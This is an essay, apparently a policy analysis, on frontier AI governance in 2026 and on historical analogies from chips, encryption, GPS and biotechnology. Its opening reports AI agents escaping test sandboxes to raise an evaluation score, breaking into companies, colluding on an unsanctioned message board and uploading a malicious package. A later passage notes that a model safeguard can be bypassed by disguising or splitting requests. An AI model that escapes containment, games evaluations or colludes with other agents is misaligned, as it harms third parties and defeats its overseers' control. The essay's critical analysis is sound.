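Testers find out whether a model can hack by letting it try, so they need to isolate the test environment from real computers. In mid-2026 that isolation failed repeatedly. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes OpenAI's July 21 disclosure that its agents, models that act on their own over many steps, had escaped a locked test environment and reached the Internet. The agents broke into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying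 to raise their score on a cybersecurity evaluation.

METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026).

Anthropic disclosed four cases of its own between July 30 and September 9. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the Internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and one uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behavior reckless but found no attempt to hide it. In another episode, an Anthropic model under test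 submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026).

Company-set safeguards did badly here. The frameworks focus on what a company must do before it releases a model, but these models did harm before anyone had to decide whether to release them. The evaluation meant to reveal a danger exposed outsiders to it. Containment failed at more than one company within months, so one firm's carelessness is unlikely to be the explanation.

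The companies deserve some credit for disclosing the break-ins, and OpenAI for pausing its own model training, although its agents had already attacked by then. It is unknown how often such incidents happen, because the public hears only about those that a company reports or a victim notices. On September 16 a coalition organized by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told the Senate that companies had not been fully open about incidents with unreleased models (ARI (2026)). The coalition asked Congress to have the government, instead of the companies, set binding standards.

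### The White House accord

The Trump administration chose a voluntary agreement. On September 29 the president and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which they called "morally binding". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a continuation of self-regulation, with a four-point plan centered on independent audits and internal controls. A White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, oversees the accord.

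The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists those the companies have now accepted. By December 31, each company must form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

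Under the accord, a company hires its own auditor and writes the standard the auditor checks it against. The standard need not exist until a month after the auditor starts, and the accord sets no date for the auditors to finish. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the accord as a path toward self-regulation but lists questions it leaves open. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

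### The Pentagon as a buyer

Government buying most visibly affected AI safeguards in a dispute over whether to remove some of them. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Early in 2026 the Pentagon insisted on the right to use the model for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused.

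The Pentagon argued that elected officials and commanders, not a software supplier, answer for how the country fights. Laws and military policy already govern surveillance and weapons. A supplier that adds its own rules might also withhold a tool in the middle of an operation. Officials said they had no plans for either use that Anthropic feared.

Anthropic replied that its models were not reliable enough to choose whom to kill. On surveillance, it argued that the law had not kept up with AI, which can combine scattered records, each legal to buy, into a detailed picture of anybody's life. "Lawful" uses would then include some that no legislator had considered.

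If the Pentagon really had no such plans, accepting the limits would have made little difference to it at first, so the quarrel was mostly about who gets to decide. The military has a good claim to decide for itself how reliable a weapon must be, but a weaker claim to decide on surveillance, where citizens are at risk and the government would be judging the limits of its own power.

The Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" when it could have bought another model. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, nearly a thousand workers at the two companies urged their employers not to give in to similar pressure, while both companies were reportedly negotiating for the arrangement Anthropic had turned down.

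The label had much wider effects than a lost contract. Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026) explains that the government also ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and told military contractors that they couldn't do even unrelated business with it. The Pentagon probably provided a small part of Anthropic's revenue, but it could threaten a much larger part because so many big companies also sell to the Pentagon.

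Courts have split on Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). She permanently blocked the measures but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude.

A month later a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's label in a separate, narrower case under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the court found "ample support" for the label, with one judge dissenting. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that the court's broad reading of the law could make contractors more careful about airing disputes with the department.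 A company that sells to the military may now hesitate to place public limits on its product.

### Government testers

Britain and the United States set up institutes to test frontier models in late 2023. The British one is now the AI Security Institute. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST, the Commerce Department agency that ran the encryption contests. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the American institute test new models before and after release.

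In 2025 CAISI's testers found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a web browser for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick that took over the model could control the user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

That exchange worked because both sides wanted the same thing. The institutes have depended on companies for access, and a company that disagrees with a finding can ignore it unless another part of the government intervenes. The containment problem can also affect government tests. Anthropic's assessment of its four break-ins mentions a separate incident that British government testers had reported.

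### Export controls on chips and models

The government has more power as a licensor. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. In January 2025 the Biden administration added a rule that set conditions on chip exports to most of the world and, for the first time, covered the weights of some advanced models. The Trump administration rescinded it that May. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell one of its more powerful chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue.

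The chip limits are hard to enforce. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes hearings in December at which members of Congress questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, about chips allegedly diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had not known of any diversion. The limits can slow a rival country's progress, but they don't make American models safer.

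In June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export powers to restrict two finished models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over national security concerns. It lifted the restrictions on June 30, after a review in which the company worked with officials (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began to return the next day, according to Stanciuc (2026), *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

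A rule about foreign sales had in effect taken a product off the market while the government examined it. Hashim and colleagues write that a bill requiring official approval before release would largely formalize what the administration already does. The common description of American policy as self-regulation is therefore only partly right, because companies write and check their own internal controls but officials can keep a model that worries them off the market. No statute specifies what tests a model must pass or how a company can appeal, so officials can use this power quickly and a later administration can easily drop it.

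In January 2025, President Trump revoked a 2023 executive order by President Biden that had required developers of the most advanced AI models to report to the government.

### Laws in Europe and the American states

The European Union is the only one of these governments with a general law on frontier models in force. Under its AI Act, developers of general-purpose models have had to publish certain information since August 2025. Those whose models pose "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce it. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it is unclear whether it covers a break-in during an internal test.

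Three American states have passed frontier AI safety laws, while Congress has not. In September the laws' lead authors called on AI companies to work together to pace development until safety research caught up (New York State Assembly (2026)). The White House has been trying to hold the states back. A December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome.

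### Pacing and the bills in Congress

A week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They feared that AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress beyond anybody's ability to control the results. They wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, such as ways to verify compliance, but they did not ask for a pause.

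The companies had practical reasons to want the government involved. A joint agreement to slow down might break antitrust law, and rivals have little reason to trust a promise that none of them can verify. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made the most detailed proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside the laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

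Members of Congress have proposed three major bills, none of which has become law yet. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in who tests the models and what a model has to pass.

| Bill | Who tests the models | What applies before release |
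|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent verification organizations | No binding federal safety standards, though the government could block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organizations | Government approval for every advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft, Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Federal safety standards, which also cover use inside the company |

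Of the three bills, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to dealing with what went wrong in the summer, because it covers models before the public can use them. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, presumably including a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. It is the only one with a Republican sponsor.

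David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The phrase describes rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Typically, a large company welcomes expensive requirements because smaller rivals can't afford them. Audits and resident evaluators would cost Anthropic little compared with its revenue but might put a start-up out of business. A law that covered only the handful of companies training the most powerful models, though, would put little burden on small firms. The waiting period is harder to classify because it would hold back whichever company was ahead, possibly Anthropic, but would also make it harder for a rival to overtake that company.

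Industry can also capture regulation by writing a weak law that takes the place of a stronger one, and the evidence for this is better. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk to a court, and would override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

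## How well the comparison with AI holds

The bills before Congress would give the government powers over AI companies much like those it once had over encryption firms. Several writers have used earlier technologies to predict how such conflicts between companies and governments develop, or to argue for a particular kind of rule. The most ambitious of these attempts appeared three years before ChatGPT's release.

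### Leung's life cycle

*Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, Leung's Oxford doctoral thesis (2019), studies what she calls strategic general purpose technologies, which have uses across the economy and could create vast wealth and substantially affect national security. She follows the state, which wants growth, military strength and protection from risks; companies, which want profit; and researchers, who want to pursue their research.

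In the phase she calls "emergence and promise", the government pays for basic research because private investors find it too uncertain. Researchers need the money, so they get along with the government. In "commercialisation and proliferation", companies take over the funding, turn the research into products and sell them abroad. The armed forces come to depend on those products and begin to worry about who else is buying them. In "consolidation and contestation", a few companies dominate the market. An accident or a case of misuse often frightens the public, the government responds with regulation, and the conflict between the government and the companies intensifies.

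Leung tested this account on aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography in the United States. In all three, private money replaced public money, the military came to rely on commercial products, and the government tried to stop companies from spreading the technology abroad. Two of the conflicts she expected each appeared in only one of the three. Companies faced public anger for selling to the state in cryptography, and researchers clashed with companies over ethics in biotechnology.

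The test is weaker than it looks because she refined the model using the same cases. She also chose those cases from seven candidates. She excluded microprocessors because she rated their relevance to security as low, but three years later the US government made advanced chips the main target of its controls on AI.

Leung's explanation of the cases that don't fit her pattern is more useful for AI. She argues that a technology follows a different course if the military started it, its industry can't survive without government orders, or its companies are invisible to the public. She classes AI as civilian in origin, and its developers don't need government orders, so biotechnology is the closest of her cases. In biotechnology, the government concentrated on economic growth for decades and turned to security mainly after the anthrax letters of 2001, when new laws restricted foreign researchers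 in the field.

### Leung's predictions since 2019

Leung expected the US government to use export controls to keep AI from adversaries. It did so with chips in 2022 and with two of Anthropic's finished models in June 2026. She deserves only moderate credit for this prediction, because the Commerce Department had signaled in November 2018 that it might control AI exports. She also expected such controls to work poorly on software, as they had with encryption, but the June 2026 controls were too brief to test this. According to Porteous and Kaplan, they came without warning, affected no other company and ended after 19 days.

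The reason for the controls is still unclear. Kreps (2026), in *The Integrated Circuit and the Future of AI Leadership*, writes that the administration cited the danger that adversaries would get advanced models and that the models would be misused in cyber operations or weapons development. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, reports that the Commerce Department never explained the controls to Anthropic, and that they came after the Pentagon had labeled the company a supply chain risk. The order of events doesn't prove that the label led to the controls, but without an explanation from the department, it is hard to tell whether they were a reprisal.

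Leung also predicted that AI companies would split over working with the government. In 2018 Google had dropped Project Maven, a Pentagon program for analyzing drone video, after more than 4,000 employees signed a letter of protest, while Booz Allen Hamilton, Raytheon and BAE Systems took on military AI work with little controversy. She therefore expected companies that the public rarely notices to do most of the selling to the military. In 2025, however, four famous companies, Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, accepted Pentagon contracts. A split did come later, when Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon over two particular uses of its model, but Anthropic had no objection to selling to the military as such.

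Her boldest prediction was that AI researchers would lose influence as companies gained control of the money. She pointed out that Amazon kept selling facial recognition to the police and Microsoft kept its contracts with immigration authorities, despite protests from their own staff. The record since then is mixed. Google and OpenAI workers signed an open letter against giving the Pentagon what Anthropic had refused to give it, while their employers were reportedly negotiating to provide it. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei spoke in favor of pacing after the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, but nobody has shown that the letter changed their minds.

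The researchers' objections have lasted. In 1984, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility campaigned against a DARPA program, arguing that artificial intelligence should not be used in situations of extreme uncertainty. Anthropic gave a similar reason in 2026 for keeping its models out of fully autonomous weapons.

The break-ins of July 2026 look like the kind of shock that Leung expected to push a technology into its contested phase. But she leaves open how such contests end. In cryptography, she thought the companies had apparently won on both exports and access to decrypted data. Her account can explain why the US government and the AI companies are in conflict, but we can't use it to predict whether any particular safeguard will survive.

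### Vermeer's four comparisons

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND study, compares AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose these mainly because influential people were already using them to argue about AI. Altman had suggested an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, while others wanted the openness of the Internet or a pause like the one biologists observed in the 1970s. Vermeer rates each technology on the features he thinks matter most for governing it.

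| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to entry | Yes | Falling over time | No | No |
| Physical assets to control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Nuclear controls worked best on things that inspectors could track. The United States failed to keep the knowledge to itself, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. But governments could monitor fissile material, weapons tests and missiles. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten have ever acquired them, including South Africa, which later gave them up.

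Vermeer argues that the case of encryption should make policymakers wary of any rule that depends on controlling software or model weights, and of any policy that sets national security against economic strength.

Self-restraint in genetic engineering has both succeeded and failed. In the early 1970s scientists worried that microbes with altered DNA might cause cancer in people, and they voluntarily stopped certain experiments. In 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed on restrictions under which the work could resume. Vermeer attributes this success to the small size of the field and the narrow, technical questions. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies, which he had created against his country's rules. Other researchers had known of his work and had not stopped him. Even many of the people who signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause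 in AI development ignored it.

Vermeer uses these cases to suggest how to choose a governance model for AI. If AI is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on physical equipment, nuclear controls are a useful model. If it poses little danger, governments can leave the rules to private standards bodies, as they did with the Internet. If it is dangerous but cheap to build, he prefers the biologists' approach, with trusted organizations such as NIST or the National Academies helping researchers agree on limits.

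Frontier AI fits two of these descriptions. Training the strongest models takes enormous amounts of computing, which suggests the nuclear approach. But a downloadable model with similar abilities follows some months later, and anyone with suitable hardware can run it. A government that controlled only the training of the strongest models would therefore soon face those abilities in downloadable models.

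Vermeer's scheme also requires agreement about the danger. In 2024 he thought that accounts of AI catastrophe lacked the detail and rigor of nuclear war scenarios, and that a shocking incident might change people's minds. The 2026 break-ins were a concrete example of the danger, and a voluntary accord followed. Congress is considering three bills, but politicians and companies still disagree about how large the danger is.

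### Porteous and Kaplan on temporary limits

Porteous and Kaplan draw their lesson from Selective Availability, the error that the Pentagon added to civilian GPS until 2000. Kaplan invests in start-ups that serve both commercial and military customers, and both authors are impressed by how quickly such companies outpaced the policy. They still think a crude government limit is useful while a technology is new, provided that somebody is building a replacement for the limit.

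Porteous and Kaplan distinguish a restriction that degrades a service from one that withholds it. Selective Availability only degraded the civilian GPS signal, and engineers found ways around it, whereas the encryption on the military signal held up much better. Porteous and Kaplan compare Selective Availability with a safeguard on Anthropic's Fable model, which passes certain risky questions, such as requests for working ransomware, to a less capable model. Because the more powerful model is still there, they expect this safeguard to wear down as well.

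That comparison is only partly right. A boat could correct its GPS reading because a receiver on a nearby pier had the same deliberate error. A user can't correct the weaker model's answer this way, because it isn't the stronger model's answer with an error added. To get the stronger model's answer, the user has to trick the system that sorts the questions, perhaps by disguising a request or breaking it into harmless-looking parts. The safeguard therefore resembles encryption for the questions it catches but provides no protection for those it misses.

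For the long term, they favor targeted denial, as when battlefield jamming replaced the deliberate worldwide error in GPS. For AI, this would mean checking who customers are, refusing service to identified bad actors and monitoring use at the point of access. They read "Pacing the Frontier" as global limits on development, which they think may help in the near term but are less sustainable.

They also point out that Selective Availability had successors under development, while research on possible successors to today's AI safeguards, such as robust evaluations and ways to verify what computers are being used for, proceeds "on the budget and timescale of a side project". This is the most persuasive part of their argument, because a temporary restriction helps only if someone uses the time to develop a replacement, and that holds even if GPS is a poor match for AI in other ways.

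### No military safeguards to lose

Kreps, a Cornell professor, argues that AI has reversed the pattern seen with chips. The Air Force sponsored Texas Instruments to build two equivalent computers, one with 9,000 separate components and the other with 587 integrated circuits, and then paid for large-scale production. It demanded reliability before chips had a commercial market. With frontier AI, private companies developed the technology and the government later became a customer.

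AI never had a demanding military standard that could erode, so the history of military chip tests is a poor forecast for it. The lack of such a standard doesn't make AI safer. Software sold to the public is a closer match, because most buyers never asked for security and Microsoft wrote its own rules only after embarrassing attacks. Leung suggests governments may also be slower to constrain industries that did not begin in defense, though she admits her three cases can't test the idea.

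The military once asked chip makers for more testing than other customers wanted, but in its dispute with Anthropic it asked for fewer restrictions than the company wanted to keep. Those restrictions concerned how the military could use the model, so the dispute is weak evidence of whether the Pentagon would pay for more reliable AI. But it is a reason to doubt that defense contracts will automatically raise safety standards.

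### Hosted models and downloadable ones

Customers of the leading AI companies send their questions to computers that those companies control and never receive the model itself. A company can turn a customer away, watch for misuse or withdraw the model from everybody. Nobody could do this with Pretty Good Privacy, the encryption program that spread around the world in 1991. A hosted model is easier to control, and in this respect it is more like the GPS satellites. However, private companies control access to the models, and the government has to persuade or compel them to restrict it.

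Porteous and Kaplan, however, see no single chokepoint for AI, because more than a dozen laboratories around the world have models not far behind the best. Some let anyone download their models.

Once people have downloaded a model, its maker can't check who they are or refuse their requests, so targeted denial stops working and Vermeer's warning about encryption applies. He adds that the free-speech dispute over publishing encryption software could recur with openly published models.

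Refusing service to dangerous customers delays them by months, whereas Selective Availability lasted ten years. A delay of months can still be useful. If a new model is unusually good at finding software flaws, its maker can give defenders access first so they can repair the worst flaws before a downloadable model matches it. The same delay is much less useful against a biological weapon, because a vaccine or a stockpile of protective equipment takes longer to prepare than a software patch.

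### The speed of change

Porteous and Kaplan observe that GPS stayed largely the same for more than a decade, while AI models improve practically every month. This counts against rules that describe a product in detail. The government's computer security ratings already had trouble keeping up with products that changed more slowly, and one set of network devices spent five years in evaluation. The older cases are a reasonable guide here, but they understate how hard it is to keep rules for AI current.

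Vermeer relates the problem to the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but can't foresee what harm it will do. By the time they can see the harm, changing the technology has become expensive. Rapid progress shortens the time between these two stages.

The June export controls showed that a government can still act quickly if it doesn't have to follow a set procedure, but the affected company got no warning and, by Zafar's account, no explanation. Kreps wants institutions that can outlast a single administration and tell lasting national interests from the preferences of whoever is in office. Rules about how a company tests and contains its models would probably stay useful longer than rules about particular models. The Pentagon made a similar change in 1989, when it began approving chip makers' processes instead of individual parts.

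### Harm to outsiders and harm from the model

Honeywell repaired its own airliner electronics under warranty, so it had a strong reason to buy reliable chips. AI customers have much less reason to pay for protection against harm to outsiders. The history of chips, in which commercial customers demanded much of what the military had wanted, is therefore less encouraging for AI. AI is more like insecure software in this respect, since that also harms people who never bought it. One remedy, used in aviation, is a regulator that can keep unsafe equipment out of use and that the public will blame for a crash.

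Earlier technologies offer less of a parallel for the danger from the AI system itself. Chips fail and ciphers have flaws, but neither looks for a way out of its test environment, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 while trying to raise their score on an evaluation. Porteous and Kaplan's remedy is aimed at hostile users, so it doesn't cover this case. Checking customers' identities would not have helped, because OpenAI was running the agents itself. Targeted denial also can't replace the limits on development envisaged in "Pacing the Frontier", which were a response to the same kind of risk.

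Bernard Peters argued in 1967 that a shared computer should treat every program as hostile, and that is good advice for handling a capable AI agent. But the hostile programs he had in mind carried out a person's plan. An agent that works out its own way around a barrier may try things that no one planned and that the barrier's builders did not anticipate.

Genetic engineering is the closest match to AI among Vermeer's four technologies. A modified microbe could accidentally escape from a laboratory and spread, and the scientists at Asilomar set rules for experiments long before there was a product to sell. That history supports applying containment rules during development, which most of the AI companies' own frameworks neglected.

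### Whether history is a guide at all

A skeptic could accept these histories and still argue that they don't apply to AI, because people had time to learn from failures in chips, computing, navigation and encryption. Researchers found the weak keys left over from the export rules 15 years after the rules changed, and the world could tolerate the delay. If a much more capable AI system escaped human control, there might be no chance to correct the mistake. Experience with recoverable failures would then be a bad guide, because it encourages people to wait and see what breaks.

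Skeptics can also object that the evidence is thin and easy to cherry-pick. A handful of mostly American cases can't establish a general rule, and people who already favor openness, inspections or a pause can each find a technology that supports their view. Vermeer himself quotes the scholar Matthijs Maas's remark that "half the lessons from history are wrong, but we don't know which half". Leung concedes that her method leaves no room for exceptional events, and allows that AI could make a single company more powerful than any before it.

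She replies that people tend to exaggerate how different a new technology is, and events since 2019 partly support her. She was arguing against a popular view that AI companies were too big to regulate. Since then, the European Union, California and the Commerce Department have all imposed rules on them. These rules may not be strong enough, but governments were clearly able to act.

The histories are also most reliable as a guide to how people and institutions behave. Whether the product is a chip or an AI model, a company that fears a rival will be tempted to cut testing, a buyer can't see most of what a supplier did, and an agency with a small share of the market can't dictate terms. The histories are a much weaker guide to how an AI system will behave or how much time there will be to correct a mistake, and the skeptic is largely right on those questions.

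In the 1970s, biologists stopped their experiments because of a harm they only suspected. They were a small community with little commercial money at stake, and AI companies are in nearly the opposite position. A voluntary pause by AI companies is therefore much less likely to hold, which strengthens the argument for having a government enforce a pause if one is ever needed.
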